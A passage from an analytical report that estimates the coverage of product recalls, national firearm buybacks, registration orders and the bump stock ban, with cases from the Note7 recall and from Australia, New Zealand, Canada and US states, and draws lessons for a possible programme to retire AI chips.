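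Many products have also gone out of use before the recall begins. In the crib and stroller recalls, CPSC staff estimated from children's ages and second-hand use that only 6.3 million of the 13 million units were still in use. Adjusting for this raised the average correction rate from 15% to only 20%, although the number of units fell by half. This is presumably because the staff averaged the recalls' separate rates and the largest recalls contained more of the disused products. The 20% figure still does not account for cribs that parents threw out because of the recall.

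Kids In Danger therefore goes too far when it infers from its 22% figure that 78% of recalled children's products remain with consumers, since some are in landfill. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate that people return or discard only 6 to 10% of recalled products, and partly attributes this to burdensome refund procedures. The discarded share must be largely guesswork, since firms cannot count what people throw out.

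This source of error should be small for AI chips, because few owners would throw away a working chip worth thousands of dollars. They might well sell it, though, which would leave the chip in use.

### Recall data since 2017

CPSC's annual correction rates for all consumer product recalls are below 65% and vary widely. CPSC's *Fiscal Year 2020 Annual Performance Report* (2021) gives 41% for 2017, 17.4% for 2018, 21.4% for 2019 and 32.6% for 2020. These figures cover a wider set of recalls than the 865 defect cases, and the method of averaging may also matter. If one firm corrects all 1,000 units in its recall and another corrects 10% of 99,000, the average of the two rates is 55%, but only 10.9% of the units are corrected. GAO describes the annual measure as total units corrected divided by total units recalled, so one very large recall with a low correction rate can pull down the figure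 for the whole year.

CPSC's *FY 2026 Budget Request*, from May 2025, sets a target response rate of 43% for both 2025 and 2026. Agencies tend to set targets near what they have recently achieved, so the actual rate may have recovered to about its 2017 level.

The underlying data are poor. Firms are supposed to report progress every month, but GAO found that in recalls closed between 2016 and 2020, a quarter of firms had reported for fewer than half the required months. CPSC's *Request for Information Regarding Consumer Product Recall Fraud* (April 2026) also warned that false claims may be distorting the redemption figures. It asked firms about doctored or artificially generated pictures of destroyed products, and about people claiming for more units than they could plausibly own. About 60% of the recalls that CPSC approved in 2025 offered a full or partial refund, which encourages both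 honest owners and fraudsters. Firms can demand more proof, but CPSC notes that this puts off legitimate claimants. A chip programme that paid for destruction on the basis of a photograph would attract the same fraud, with far more money at stake per item.

### The Note7 recall, month by month

The recall of Samsung's Galaxy Note7 phone was far more successful than the typical recall. Samsung launched the phone in August 2016 and had shipped 2.5 million by September 2, when it began recalling them because batteries had caught fire. About two weeks later, the CPSC announced a formal recall of the 1 million phones sold in the United States. Some of the replacement phones then also caught fire, and on October 11 Samsung abandoned the model, so owners had to accept a refund or a different phone.

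Owners could return the phone to the shop or carrier that sold it. Pressman (2016) reported in *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices* that Samsung added a $100 bill credit for anyone who chose another Samsung phone and $25 for anyone who took a refund or switched brands. Keeping the phone also became less convenient in October, when the US aviation regulator banned it from all aircraft, even when switched off, according to VentureBeat.

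By early November Samsung had replaced nearly 85% of the recalled American phones. It then announced a software update that would stop the battery charging beyond 60% and show a warning whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. On December 9 Samsung reported that owners had returned more than 93% of the phones, and announced a final update that would stop the phone charging at all or working as a mobile device.

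Samsung planned to release the final update on December 19, but the carriers distributed it on their own schedules. MacRumors (2016) listed T-Mobile for December 27, AT&T and Verizon for January 5, and Sprint for January 8. The return rate had passed 96% by January 11 (Mishra, 2017, *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung*). In mid-January it was 97% in the United States and 96% worldwide. A former executive director of the CPSC called a 97% rate "almost unheard of" in Consumerist's *Samsung Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017).

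### How much the software can explain

Most owners had returned their phones before Samsung restricted charging in the United States. The two updates together can account for at most 12 percentage points of the 97 percent return rate, and the final one for at most 4. However, the later returns were a larger share of the phones still outstanding than of all the phones recalled.

| Period | New pressure on US owners | Outstanding at start | Outstanding at end | Share of outstanding phones returned |
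|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to early November | Refund or exchange, bill credits, flight ban | 100% | 15% | 85% |
| Early November to December 9 | 60% charging limit and constant warnings | 15% | 7% | 53% |
| December 9 to mid-January | Final update, first announced and then sent | 7% | 3% | 57% |

Each update coincided with the return of slightly more than half the remaining phones. The remaining stock shrank at about the same pace in the five weeks before Samsung announced the final update as in the five or six weeks after, so the figures show no obvious acceleration. The final update may still have helped, as Mishra says. If the last owners were the most stubborn, returns would have slowed without a stronger push, and the three data points fit that explanation as well as they fit the update having no effect.

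The dates weaken a little further the case that the update itself brought phones back. When Samsung reported on January 11 that more than 96% had been returned, Verizon and AT&T had been sending the update for six days at most. Many of the phones returned after December 9 were probably returned before any update could disable them. Their owners may have been reacting to the announcement that their phones would soon be useless, or they may have been slow to return them.

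The release was staggered, so if T-Mobile's customers had returned their phones sooner than Verizon's, that would have been evidence that disabling phones prompts returns. But Samsung announced only national and worldwide totals. The worldwide return rate of 96% doesn't settle the question either, because although the final update applied only to American phones, Samsung restricted charging in other markets too.

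The first 85% is easier to understand. The phone was expensive and Samsung offered a full refund. Most owners had bought it only weeks earlier, so few phones had changed hands. The danger was in the news, and every airport reminded travellers of it. The carriers billed their customers every month and could reach them on the recalled device. AT&T texted every Note7 user about the final update, according to eWEEK's *Samsung Galaxy Note7 Software Update to Disable Charging Entirely*. In *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (2017), the CPSC's chairman credited Samsung and the carriers with fully carrying out a comprehensive programme. Because so many favourable conditions were present at once, this case alone can't show which of them mattered most.

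### Verizon's refusal and the phones that stayed in use

Verizon, the largest American carrier, at first refused to distribute the final update because, it said, customers with no other phone would be unable to call their families or the emergency services. On December 16 Verizon (2016) agreed to distribute it, but not until January 5, so that people could still make emergency calls over the holidays. The delay left defective batteries in use for more than two weeks after Samsung's release date. Verizon's concern was still reasonable, since disabling a product remotely can create a new danger for people who depend on it. Verizon, rather than Samsung, controlled whether and when its customers received the update.

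Pressman (2017) reported on January 17, in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones*, that "thousands" of Verizon's customers were still using the phone after the update went out, having somehow avoided installing it. Verizon said it would redirect all their outgoing calls to customer service, except those to 911. This restriction worked from the network, so it didn't depend on the phone's software. Verizon also threatened to bill these customers for the full price of the phone because they had already been reimbursed. Evidently some people had taken the money and kept the phone. A programme can prevent this by paying only when it receives the item.

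Remote disabling can therefore persuade an owner to hand the item in, and take it out of use if he doesn't. The return rate measures only the first effect. If an owner kept a Note7 that the final update had disabled, it counted as unreturned even though it was covered in the sense used here, so American coverage was probably somewhat above 97%. Worldwide, Samsung's *Our safety promise* reports 3 million phones sold and more than 96% returned by January 23, 2017, which leaves up to 120,000 unreturned. It is unknown how many of those still worked. Most AI chips now in use have no remote off switch, so a programme to retire them would have to rely on whatever persuaded the first 85% of Note7 owners.

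## National firearm buybacks with compensation

Gun bans are a closer parallel to retiring AI chips than recalls are, because owners must give up property that works and that most of them want to keep. The national programmes that followed such bans combined a compulsory buyback with an amnesty.

Each of these programmes followed a mass shooting:

| Programme | Guns banned | Payment | Penalty for keeping one | Official records of the banned guns |
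|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | Semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns | Listed price for each model | Set by each state | Registers in some states only |
| Great Britain, 1997 | Almost all handguns | Flat sum, listed price or individual valuation | Up to 10 years in prison | Every lawfully held handgun |
| New Zealand, 2019–20 | Most semi-automatic guns | 95%, 70% or 25% of a listed price | Up to 5 years in prison | Only "military-style" semi-automatics |
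| Canada, bans from 2020 | About 2,500 types of gun | Set price, adjustable after inspection | Loss of gun licence, possible prosecution | Some types only |

How well the police knew the number of banned guns depended on what the licensing law had made owners report years earlier.

### Australia, 1996–97

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. The federal government and all the states agreed to ban the types of gun listed above and to buy them back with money from a one-off tax. By the time the buyback ended in September 1997, owners had surrendered about 650,000 guns.

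New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General describes some of what New Zealand's police later learned by consulting their Australian counterparts. The Australians had set a price for each make and type of gun, with different prices for new and used ones, and had relied heavily on gun dealers as collection points. They advised New Zealand to buy back magazines as well as guns, and to accept guns that people had held illegally all along, without prosecuting or paying them.

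There is little serious doubt about how many guns Australia collected, but the number of banned guns that existed is uncertain. Before 1996, New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania did not register ordinary rifles and shotguns, and New South Wales and Queensland are two of the three most populous states. Shooting organisations have argued that a large share of the banned guns were never handed in, while supporters of the law have tended to treat the buyback as close to complete, but neither side can prove its case from the records.

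The usual claim that the buyback removed about a fifth of Australia's guns doesn't give the coverage rate, because that fifth is a share of all guns, including bolt-action rifles and other types that stayed legal. If 650,000 was a fifth of the total, Australia had about 3.25 million guns. If a quarter of those were of the banned types, coverage was 80%. If the banned types made up 40%, it was 50%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how widely coverage could vary even if both the 650,000 and the "fifth" are accepted.

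### Great Britain's handgun ban

Britain had much better records. After a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland, in March 1996, Parliament passed two Acts in 1997. The first banned handguns above .22 calibre and the second banned nearly all the rest. Private owners already needed a police certificate that listed each handgun, so the police could check their files and ask each holder what had happened to each gun.

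When the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, announced the first ban in October 1996, he expected it to remove about 160,000 handguns, or 80% of those legally held, which implies a total of about 200,000. Owners surrendered about 162,000 under the two Acts together, or 81% of that total.

This is probably a minimum for compliance among certificate holders, because owners could also comply by selling their guns abroad or having them permanently deactivated, though Howard was speaking in round numbers. But the certificates covered only lawful owners, so criminals' handguns were missing from both the number surrendered and the total. A register of AI chips built from manufacturers' sales records would have the same gap if smugglers had already taken some of the chips.

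### New Zealand's scheme

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the government reclassified many semi-automatic guns by executive order. Parliament passed a full ban almost unanimously on April 11, and the buyback ran from June 20 to December 20.

The police made it easy to comply. They held 605 collection events, mostly in community halls and stadiums, and approved 43 gun dealers as collection points. Owners with many guns could have officers come to their homes. At the events, a machine bent each gun in three places before its owner left. The number of guns handed in rose towards the end of the buyback, as it had in Australia.

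To set prices, the police hired the accounting firm KPMG, which prepared a base price for each make and model from its market value just before the attacks. Owners received 95% of that price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. KPMG also had to consider that owners might take guns apart, because some guns were worth more in parts than assembled. The first list, published in June, had 314 guns. By October the police had expanded it to 454, partly because they had not known which types people owned.

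In a survey, 78% of owners thought their payment was fair. But the interviewers found all 438 respondents at collection events, so the survey missed anyone who stayed away because of the price.

Assessors rated 58% of the guns handed in to New Zealand's buyback as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor. This is relevant to AI chips, whose owners might hand in their oldest first. Gun owners don't seem to have surrendered their worst guns first on a large scale, perhaps because the price depended on make and condition, or because a banned gun was equally illegal to keep in any condition. However, nobody has assessed the guns that owners kept.

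Licensed dealers received only what their stock had cost them, whereas private owners got a price closer to retail, so a dealer could gain by presenting shop stock as personal property. The police meant to bar dealers from using the public events, but the control did not work at first, and about 20% of dealers handed in personal items there before the police fixed it. The police accepted the dealers' word that the guns were their own but planned to review the payments. A chip buyback that paid resellers less than users would give resellers the same incentive to present stock as their own property.

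By December 20 the police had paid NZ$102 million in compensation, and they expected the final bill to be about NZ$120 million. They had budgeted NZ$18 million for administration in March 2019, before they knew what the technology would cost. According to the *Auditor-General's overview*, they later expected to spend up to NZ$35 million, or roughly NZ$570 for each gun collected or modified. Computing alone cost about NZ$9.4 million. Each event typically needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors.

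### How the police estimated the stock

By February 13, 2020, the police had collected or modified 61,332 guns. (A modified gun stays with its owner after a gunsmith has permanently altered it to comply with the new law, for example by reducing how many rounds it can hold.)

The police could not look up how many prohibited guns there had been. New Zealand once had a general paper register of guns, but a check found that 66% of its entries were wrong in some way, and officials decided it cost more than it was worth. From 1983 the law required owners to have a licence but not to register individual guns, except for pistols and a few restricted types.

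So the police estimated the total number of guns of each type and multiplied it by a guess at the share that the new law prohibited. For the estimate of March 20, 2019, they counted all 13,175 recorded military-style semi-automatics as prohibited. They then assumed that the law covered between 5% and 20% of the country's 758,811 rifles, and between 1% and 2% of its 379,405 shotguns. In symbols,

N = M + 758,811r + 379,405s

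where M is the number of recorded military-style guns, r the prohibited share of rifles and s the prohibited share of shotguns. The low assumptions give 54,910 guns and the high ones 172,525.

Two weeks later the police made a cruder estimate by rounding the country's total to 1.2 million guns of all types and taking 5% and 20% of it, or 60,000 and 240,000. In June, KPMG repeated the first estimate's method with a slightly higher count of military-style guns. The estimates appear in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*. Dividing 61,332 by each estimate gives the coverage it implies.

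| Estimate | Low | High | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, March 20, 2019 | 54,910 | 172,525 | 36% to over 100% |
| Police, April 2, 2019 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 26% to over 100% |
| KPMG, June 7, 2019 | 56,021 | 173,636 | 35% to over 100% |

The usual range of 55,000 to 240,000 combines figures from two methods. The upper figure is weaker because it applies one percentage to every gun in the country. The police had earlier used that percentage only for rifles, and thought that no more than 2% of shotguns were affected. Estimating each type of gun separately lowers the top of the range to about 174,000 and raises the lowest estimate of coverage from 26% to 35%.

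The lower figure is too low, since the police went on to collect or modify more guns than that. More guns remained, because police had yet to finish 144 of 517 dealers' claims and had received 1,750 applications from people such as pest controllers and collectors who wanted permission to keep prohibited guns. The true total was therefore above 61,332 by an unknown amount.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from r, the prohibited share of rifles. Each percentage point of r adds 7,588 guns to the estimate. If the law covered 10% of rifles and 1.5% of shotguns, New Zealand had about 97,000 prohibited guns and the scheme reached 63% of them. The 10% figure is a plausible middle case, but there is no evidence that it is more accurate than 7% or 15%.

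The police asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research (NZIER) whether the estimates could be improved. NZIER had medium confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the prohibited share, and it expected that confidence to stay low even after "significant investment". This was because customs categories for imports did not match the legal definition and owners could change a gun's legal status themselves. For example, fitting a large magazine to an ordinary semi-automatic could turn it into a military-style one. AI chips should be easier to classify, because an owner can't turn one model into another by swapping a part.

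The Auditor-General, John Ryan, praised how the police ran the scheme but declined to draw a conclusion about compliance. He wrote that without a reliable count of the guns still in the community, he also could not determine whether the scheme had given value for money. This seems right, since 61,332 guns are consistent with coverage of 35% or 95%.

### The guns on record

New Zealand did have records for one group, the owners of military-style semi-automatics. Before the ban, these owners needed a special permission called an E endorsement in addition to a licence, and the police kept a list of the guns held under it. The police also telephoned these owners directly.

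The list contained 15,037 guns. By February 20, 2020, owners had handed in 10,009, or 67%. Another 4,211 were in progress, meaning they were part of a dealer's claim, awaiting special valuation, or subject to an application to keep them. That left 817 to trace. The Auditor-General's office combines the first two groups and reports that 95% had been "either collected or accounted for". Some of the 4,211 guns were going to stay with their owners legally, so the difference between collected and accounted-for guns is the same as that between repaired and deemed-compliant cars in Australia's airbag recall.

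The 67% figure is firm by the standards of this subject, and it would have risen as the police finished the pending cases. Coverage of the unrecorded guns is much less certain. If the total of 61,332 includes the 10,009 recorded guns, about 51,000 unrecorded guns were handed in or modified. By the type-by-type estimates, there were between about 42,000 and 159,000 unrecorded guns in total, so coverage was somewhere between 32% and 100%.

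The 95% figure is not a reliable estimate for the unrecorded guns. Owners with E endorsements had already accepted closer police scrutiny than other gun owners, and they knew the police had their names. An owner whose gun wasn't on any list could keep it with much less risk of discovery.

The records also had faults. At different times the police put the number of E-endorsement guns at 13,175, 14,286 and 15,037. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, which reproduces a report by the police, gives one cause. When an owner sold a gun, staff sometimes added it to the buyer's licence without removing it from the seller's, so one gun could appear twice. Some of the 817 missing guns may therefore have been duplicate entries. A register can overstate a stock as well as understate it, and an overstatement makes a programme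 seem to have missed more than it did.

### What the new register can show

New Zealand ran a second buyback from February to May 2021, after Parliament had passed further gun laws. Because of NZIER's advice, the police did no more work on estimating how many guns were prohibited in 2019 and focused on a new national register. They planned to open it in mid-2023 and complete it in 2028, filling it as owners renewed their licences or bought and sold guns.

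The register should greatly improve the estimate of how many guns lawful owners have, but it is unlikely to show how many banned guns the 2019 buyback missed. Surrendered guns won't be on it, and people who illegally kept theirs have good reason not to come forward. The police expect it to track "legally held firearms", which excludes most of what the buyback missed. The guns should have been counted before the ban, when owners had nothing to lose by answering truthfully. Governments that may one day want to retire AI chips can still count them before announcing any ban.

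### Canada's pilot and declaration period

Canada has taken far longer. It banned a first group of guns in May 2020 and added more in December 2024 and March 2025. The bans now cover about 2,500 types, including the AR-15 and the Ruger Mini-14. Owners had to register AR-15s, but Parliament abolished the register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so the government had no current national list of many of the guns it later banned.

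Owners can decline the government's payment, but they must then have the gun deactivated at their own expense, give it to the police without compensation, or export it. Owners who do none of these before the amnesty ends can lose their gun licence and face prosecution.

The government piloted the scheme for private owners in Nova Scotia in autumn 2025. In six weeks it collected 25 guns (Lethbridge Herald, *Feds say 25 banned guns were collected and destroyed*, 2026) from 16 people (Unpublished, *Feds say 16 people participated in firearms 'buyback' pilot*). The public safety department concluded that owners needed clearer and more timely instructions. The pilot did not predict the national result well.

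On January 19, 2026, the Canadian government notified every holder of a valid gun licence that the national scheme was open. Owners had until March 31 to declare their guns, which would be collected later (Government of Canada, 2026). By the deadline, 37,869 people had declared more than 67,000 guns (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026). Many waited until the last few days. The government was citing 51,000 declarations on March 27, when Wilson's *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (2026) attacked the scheme, so about a quarter of the final number came after that. Late additions brought the total above 68,000 by June.

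The usual denominator is 136,000, which makes the declared share 50%, but news reports describe that figure in two ways. The Lethbridge Herald's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) calls it the number of guns for which the government had set aside compensation. A later version of the same story, CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026), calls it the number the government expected to be eligible. These can differ, because a government can set aside money for fewer guns than it thinks exist. Wilson, who writes for a gun owners' lobby, complains that the official target has moved from 136,000 to 151,000 and then to 155,000. With the highest of these, the declared share falls to 44%.

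Businesses had more than 12,000 guns collected and destroyed in a first phase that ended in April 2025. By the time the second phase closed on June 4, 2026, they had claimed compensation for another 61,900, almost as many as all private owners declared. A shop cannot legally sell a banned gun, so its stock is worth little unless the government buys it. A programme that counts business stock together with privately owned guns will seem to have reached more users than it has, as a consumer recall does when it counts unsold goods.

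The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) did add them together, and reported that over 142,000 guns had been "declared, collected, or destroyed". Only the first 12,000 had definitely been destroyed by then. The 142,000 also shouldn't be compared with the 136,000, which was for private owners only.

### How many declared guns Canada has collected

The government still hasn't published the number of guns it collected from private owners. PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), a scorecard from a Canadian gun-control group, notes that the scheme ended in October without a final count. On December 4, the public safety department told Parliament that it would report only after operations ended, but gave no date, according to Rebel News' *No appeal if Ottawa cuts your gun buyback payment, Public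 Safety admits*. Operations were evidently still under way. The department had extended the shipping deadline because some owners invited to ship their guns could not find a carrier to take them.

The federal scheme will not collect every declared gun. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws that obstruct it, and PolySeSouvient estimates that about 8,600 declared guns remain uncollected there. That estimate matches the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026), which lists 7,334 for Alberta and 1,255 for Saskatchewan. If the scheme collected all the guns declared outside those provinces, it recovered about 59,000 from private owners, or 38% to 44% of the official targets. The real number may be lower, because owners can withdraw after declaring and Wilson's group urged them to do so.

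Payouts also suggest that declarations ran well ahead of completed purchases for months. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, published in November, found that sum in a departmental disclosure. The department did not state the period covered. The government had earmarked almost C$250 million for 136,000 guns, or about C$1,800 each. At that average, C$58.4 million would pay for about 32,000 guns. This is a rough inference, and later payments would add to the total.

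Provincial opposition may also have reduced the number of guns declared. Owners in British Columbia declared 15,600 guns, and owners in Alberta declared fewer than half as many, though the two provinces have similar populations. PolySeSouvient blames low participation on obstruction by the provinces and misinformation from the gun lobby. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell how much of the gap is due to refusal without knowing how many banned guns each province had.

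Owners who declared nothing are under little pressure for now. The amnesty was due to end on October 30, 2026. In March the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and in June the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the court's decision, which the government expects in 2027. Some owners are presumably waiting to see whether the ban survives. PolySeSouvient concludes that at least half the banned guns in private hands were never declared, but that is correct only if 136,000 is close to the true number. An undeclared gun may also no longer be in use, since its owner may have deactivated or exported it. Coverage in Canada therefore remains unknown, and the penalty has not yet had a real test.

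### Australia after the Bondi attack

Australia announced a new national buyback after the mass shooting at Bondi, in Sydney, in December 2025. This time most states have stayed out, and in late October 2026 New South Wales was still the only one taking part. The Australian Capital Territory has also joined, as SBS News' *ACT signs on to federal firearms buyback scheme* (2026) reported in August.

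Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in August that the New South Wales buyback would start in November, according to Gulf Times' *Australia gun buyback to start in November, PM Albanese says* (2026). Six police stations were to begin accepting guns on November 2. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported a forecast that owners could return hundreds of thousands of guns, but no count of surrendered guns appears to be public yet.

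When results do come, they should be easier to judge than those of 1996–97. New South Wales now registers the guns of licensed owners, so the state can compare the guns people hand in with those registered to them. Its new law also limits how many guns one person may own, and the police can use the register to work out who is over the limit and by how many guns. No Australian official could do that nationwide in 1996. But because the other states have refused to take part, a high compliance rate in New South Wales would be weak evidence about the country as a whole. A programme to retire AI chips would face the same problem if only some of the countries that hold them took part.

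## Gun amnesties, city buybacks and registration orders

Several American states have tried to build a register like the one in New South Wales, through laws that banned further sales of certain guns and required existing owners to register theirs. Owners could keep their guns and only had to tell the police about them, but most appear not to have complied.

### Registration orders in New York, Connecticut and Illinois

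The orders cover what American law calls assault weapons. Definitions vary by state, but these are mainly semi-automatic guns with military-style features, such as the AR-15 rifle. California issued a similar order more than two decades before the other states. New York (with its SAFE Act) and Connecticut passed their laws in 2013, after the massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, and Illinois followed in January 2023.

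| State and date of count | Registered | Estimated stock | Basis of the estimate | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1990 | About 7,000 guns | 300,000 guns | Unknown | 2% |
| Connecticut, end of 2013 | 47,916 guns | 115,000 guns | Gun industry, from background checks | 42% |
| Connecticut, end of 2013 | 47,916 guns | 372,000 guns | Gun industry, from national sales | 13% |
| New York, June 2015 | 44,485 guns | 1 million guns | Gun industry | 4% |
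| Illinois, January 1, 2024 | 29,357 owners | 480,000 owners | National opinion poll | 6% |

The California figures come from The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry* (2015). Nobody had counted the stock in any of these states, so the accuracy of the last column depends on the estimates.

New York officials ignored and then refused a radio host's request for the state's figure, and released it only after he sued, according to Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016). Washington Free Beacon's *New Yorkers Defy Cuomo’s SAFE Act* attributes the estimate of 1 million to the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association. A newspaper summary in NRA-ILA's *Low registration stats suggest low compliance with Gov. Cuomo's landmark SAFE Act* (2015) attributes nearly the same number to unnamed law enforcement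 experts, who may have got it from the NSSF.

Connecticut's count provides a check that doesn't depend on the industry. The state has about a fifth of New York's population, but its owners registered slightly more guns. If both states had the same number of these guns per person, the share registered in New York was less than a fifth of the share in Connecticut, and so at most about 19% even if Connecticut's owners registered every gun. That limit may be too low, because New York City had its own ban long before 2013 and probably had fewer of these guns per person.

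The two Connecticut estimates both came from the NSSF but differ by a factor of three. Haar (2014), in *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, explains how the NSSF reached them. For the lower estimate, it started with the 460,000 background checks that dealers had run on Connecticut residents buying rifles since late 1998. About 25% of rifles sold in that period were AR-15s, which gives 115,000. This estimate omits private sales and other types of gun that the law covered. The higher one, derived from national sales and manufacturing figures, is an estimate of how many rifles in the state use large magazines, and the law did not cover all of those rifles.

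The NSSF thinks registration can never work, and a high estimate of the number of guns makes it look as if more owners defied the law. But even its lower estimate implies that most of the guns went unregistered. Some had left the state legally, since owners could sell them elsewhere or move them to a second home. Haar thinks these cases probably don't explain most of the gap between estimated and registered guns. That seems right, though he had no data on them.

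### The 1.2% figure for Illinois

The figure usually quoted for Illinois is the 1.2% of licensed gun owners who registered by the deadline. It understates compliance because it counts all 2.4 million licence holders, most of whom probably never owned a banned gun. WBEZ's *Illinois assault weapon registrations by the numbers* (2024) compares it with a national poll in which 20% of gun owners said they owned an AR-15. If the same share applied in Illinois, there would be 480,000 owners, and 6% of them would have registered.

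But WBEZ also reports that gun advocates and experts put the number of licence holders with banned guns in the tens of thousands. If there were fewer than 100,000, at least 29% registered. A gun dealer told the Chicago Sun-Times, in a story NPR Illinois carried as *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024), that he would be amazed if the state had fewer than 10 million banned guns. That would be about four for every licence holder. These estimates are too far apart for the Illinois register to be much use in measuring coverage.

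The state also made compliance unnecessarily hard. It opened the registration website only three months before the deadline, and the police did not formally adopt the rules on which guns were covered until two weeks after the deadline. Many owners waited, and the number of registrants nearly doubled in the final week, according to the Washington Examiner's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*. More than 6,000 people then registered another 11,802 guns in January, when the website was still open and the law set no penalty for being late. Counts taken on the day of a deadline can therefore miss much late compliance. California's register had grown to about 145,000 guns by 2015, although the state had also several times widened its definition of which guns were covered.

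### Why owners did not register

Owners who did not register their guns were unlikely to be caught. In Connecticut, keeping an unregistered gun was a felony, but the state's top criminal justice official ruled out an aggressive search. He said the police could write to people who had passed a background check for a rifle covered by the law but had not registered one, which would have been a cheap way to find some of them. In Illinois, a first offence is only a misdemeanour, and more than 80 county sheriffs announced that they would not enforce the law or comply with it. The sheriff's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, supported the law but told WBEZ that it could find an unregistered gun only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime.

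The sheriffs' refusals don't fully explain why registration rates varied within Illinois. In rural White County, where the sheriff promised to leave owners alone, 23 people registered, or 0.5% of licence holders. Kendall County's sheriff also opposed the law, yet his county had one of the highest rates, at 1.7%. These differences may simply reflect how many people owned guns covered by the law.

GBH's *Flouting the law, some New Yorkers won't register guns* (2015) reports that many owners also saw registration as a first step towards confiscation. That fear is reasonable when the order to register comes with a ban, which is another reason to count AI chips before announcing any ban.

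Some owners had a selfish reason to register. One in Connecticut complained that without registration he could not take his rifle to a shooting range, which would leave him with "a $600 toy sitting in the closet", according to Connecticut Public (2014). The owner of an unregistered AI chip would still make money from it, but might have trouble renting it out openly.

Owners in Illinois may also be waiting for the courts. A federal appeals court upheld the state's assault weapons ban on July 9, 2026 (CBS News, *Illinois assault weapons ban upheld by federal appeals court, overturning lower-court ruling*). A week earlier, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a challenge to a similar law in Cook County (Meisel, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Illinois’ ban on assault weapons, high-capacity magazines*). One Illinois dealer had been offering to store customers' guns during the litigation, or to sell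 them a part that made the rifle legal and could be removed if the courts overturned the ban.

### The federal ban on bump stocks

A bump stock is an attachment that uses a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to make it fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A gunman used several when he killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017. In December 2018 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns. Owners had until March 26, 2019 to destroy them or leave them at an ATF office. They received no compensation, and anyone who kept one risked up to ten years in prison.

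ATF (2018) estimated that the public held between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. It had no records of buyers, so it worked from sales. For the low figure, it assumed sales of 35,000 a year for eight years, a rate taken from a single early report. For the high figure, which it preferred, it kept 35,000 for the first two years and used about 75,000 for each of the other six. The 75,000 comes from an assumed population of shops:

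(4 large × 4,400) + (755 midrange × 60) + (1,511 small × 8) ≈ 75,000 a year

Midrange shops account for 60% of that total. ATF took its figure of 60 sales a year per shop from one retailer mentioned in a public comment, and simply assumed that a third of the shops outside the big four were midrange. The estimate also leaves out homemade devices and doesn't subtract those that owners had already thrown away.

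ATF estimated the owners' loss at $102.5 million, but its spending table covers only seven years of sales, while its estimate of 520,000 devices covers eight. Adding the missing year at ATF's prices brings the loss to about $118 million.

By April 4, 2019, owners had abandoned 582 bump stocks to ATF and handed over another 98 that they wanted back if the courts struck down the ban, according to records that The Washington Times (2019) obtained. These 680 devices were between 0.13% and 0.24% of the estimated total.

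This percentage is almost useless as a measure of compliance. An owner could obey the rule by breaking the device with a hammer and putting it in the bin, and nobody would record it. If S is the number handed to the authorities, D the number destroyed privately and N the stock, coverage is

C = (S + D) / N

The ATF count gives only part of S, because owners could also go to the local police, and it doesn't measure D. If 400,000 bump stocks existed and owners had privately destroyed 100,000, coverage would have been about 25% and ATF would still have counted 680. An ATF spokesman told the Toledo Blade (2019) that the number of abandonments would not give an accurate picture of compliance. Destroying a bump stock privately was probably also more convenient than taking it to a federal office shortly before owning it became a crime.

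Gun-rights advocates interpreted the low count as defiance. Alan Gottlieb of the Second Amendment Foundation said he knew of nobody who had turned one in, though he also thought most owners probably had not heard of the requirement. Owners who had complied were unlikely to tell him, and the true compliance rate is unknown.

Unsold bump stocks were much easier to collect. RW Arms, a Texas dealer, handed over its remaining inventory for shredding. PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* puts the number at about 60,000, while The Washington Times puts it at more than 73,000. Either figure is around a hundred times what ATF collected from the public. RW Arms had also advertised the last chance to buy with a countdown clock on its website, so the delay between the announcement and the ban gave people time to buy more.

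Washington State offered $150 for each bump stock and used up its $150,000 fund within weeks, buying about 1,000 devices. The state has roughly 2.3% of the American population. If it had the same share of the country's bump stocks, the buyback collected between 8% and 16% of those in the state, compared with well under 1% for ATF's unpaid programme nationwide. Payment clearly brought in devices that the federal order alone did not. But part of the difference is that more devices were counted, because owners who would otherwise have destroyed them at home now had a reason to take them to the police. An AI chip programme that paid for surrender would also collect more chips and get a better count. If it let owners destroy chips themselves, it would need an inspector present to confirm how many were destroyed.

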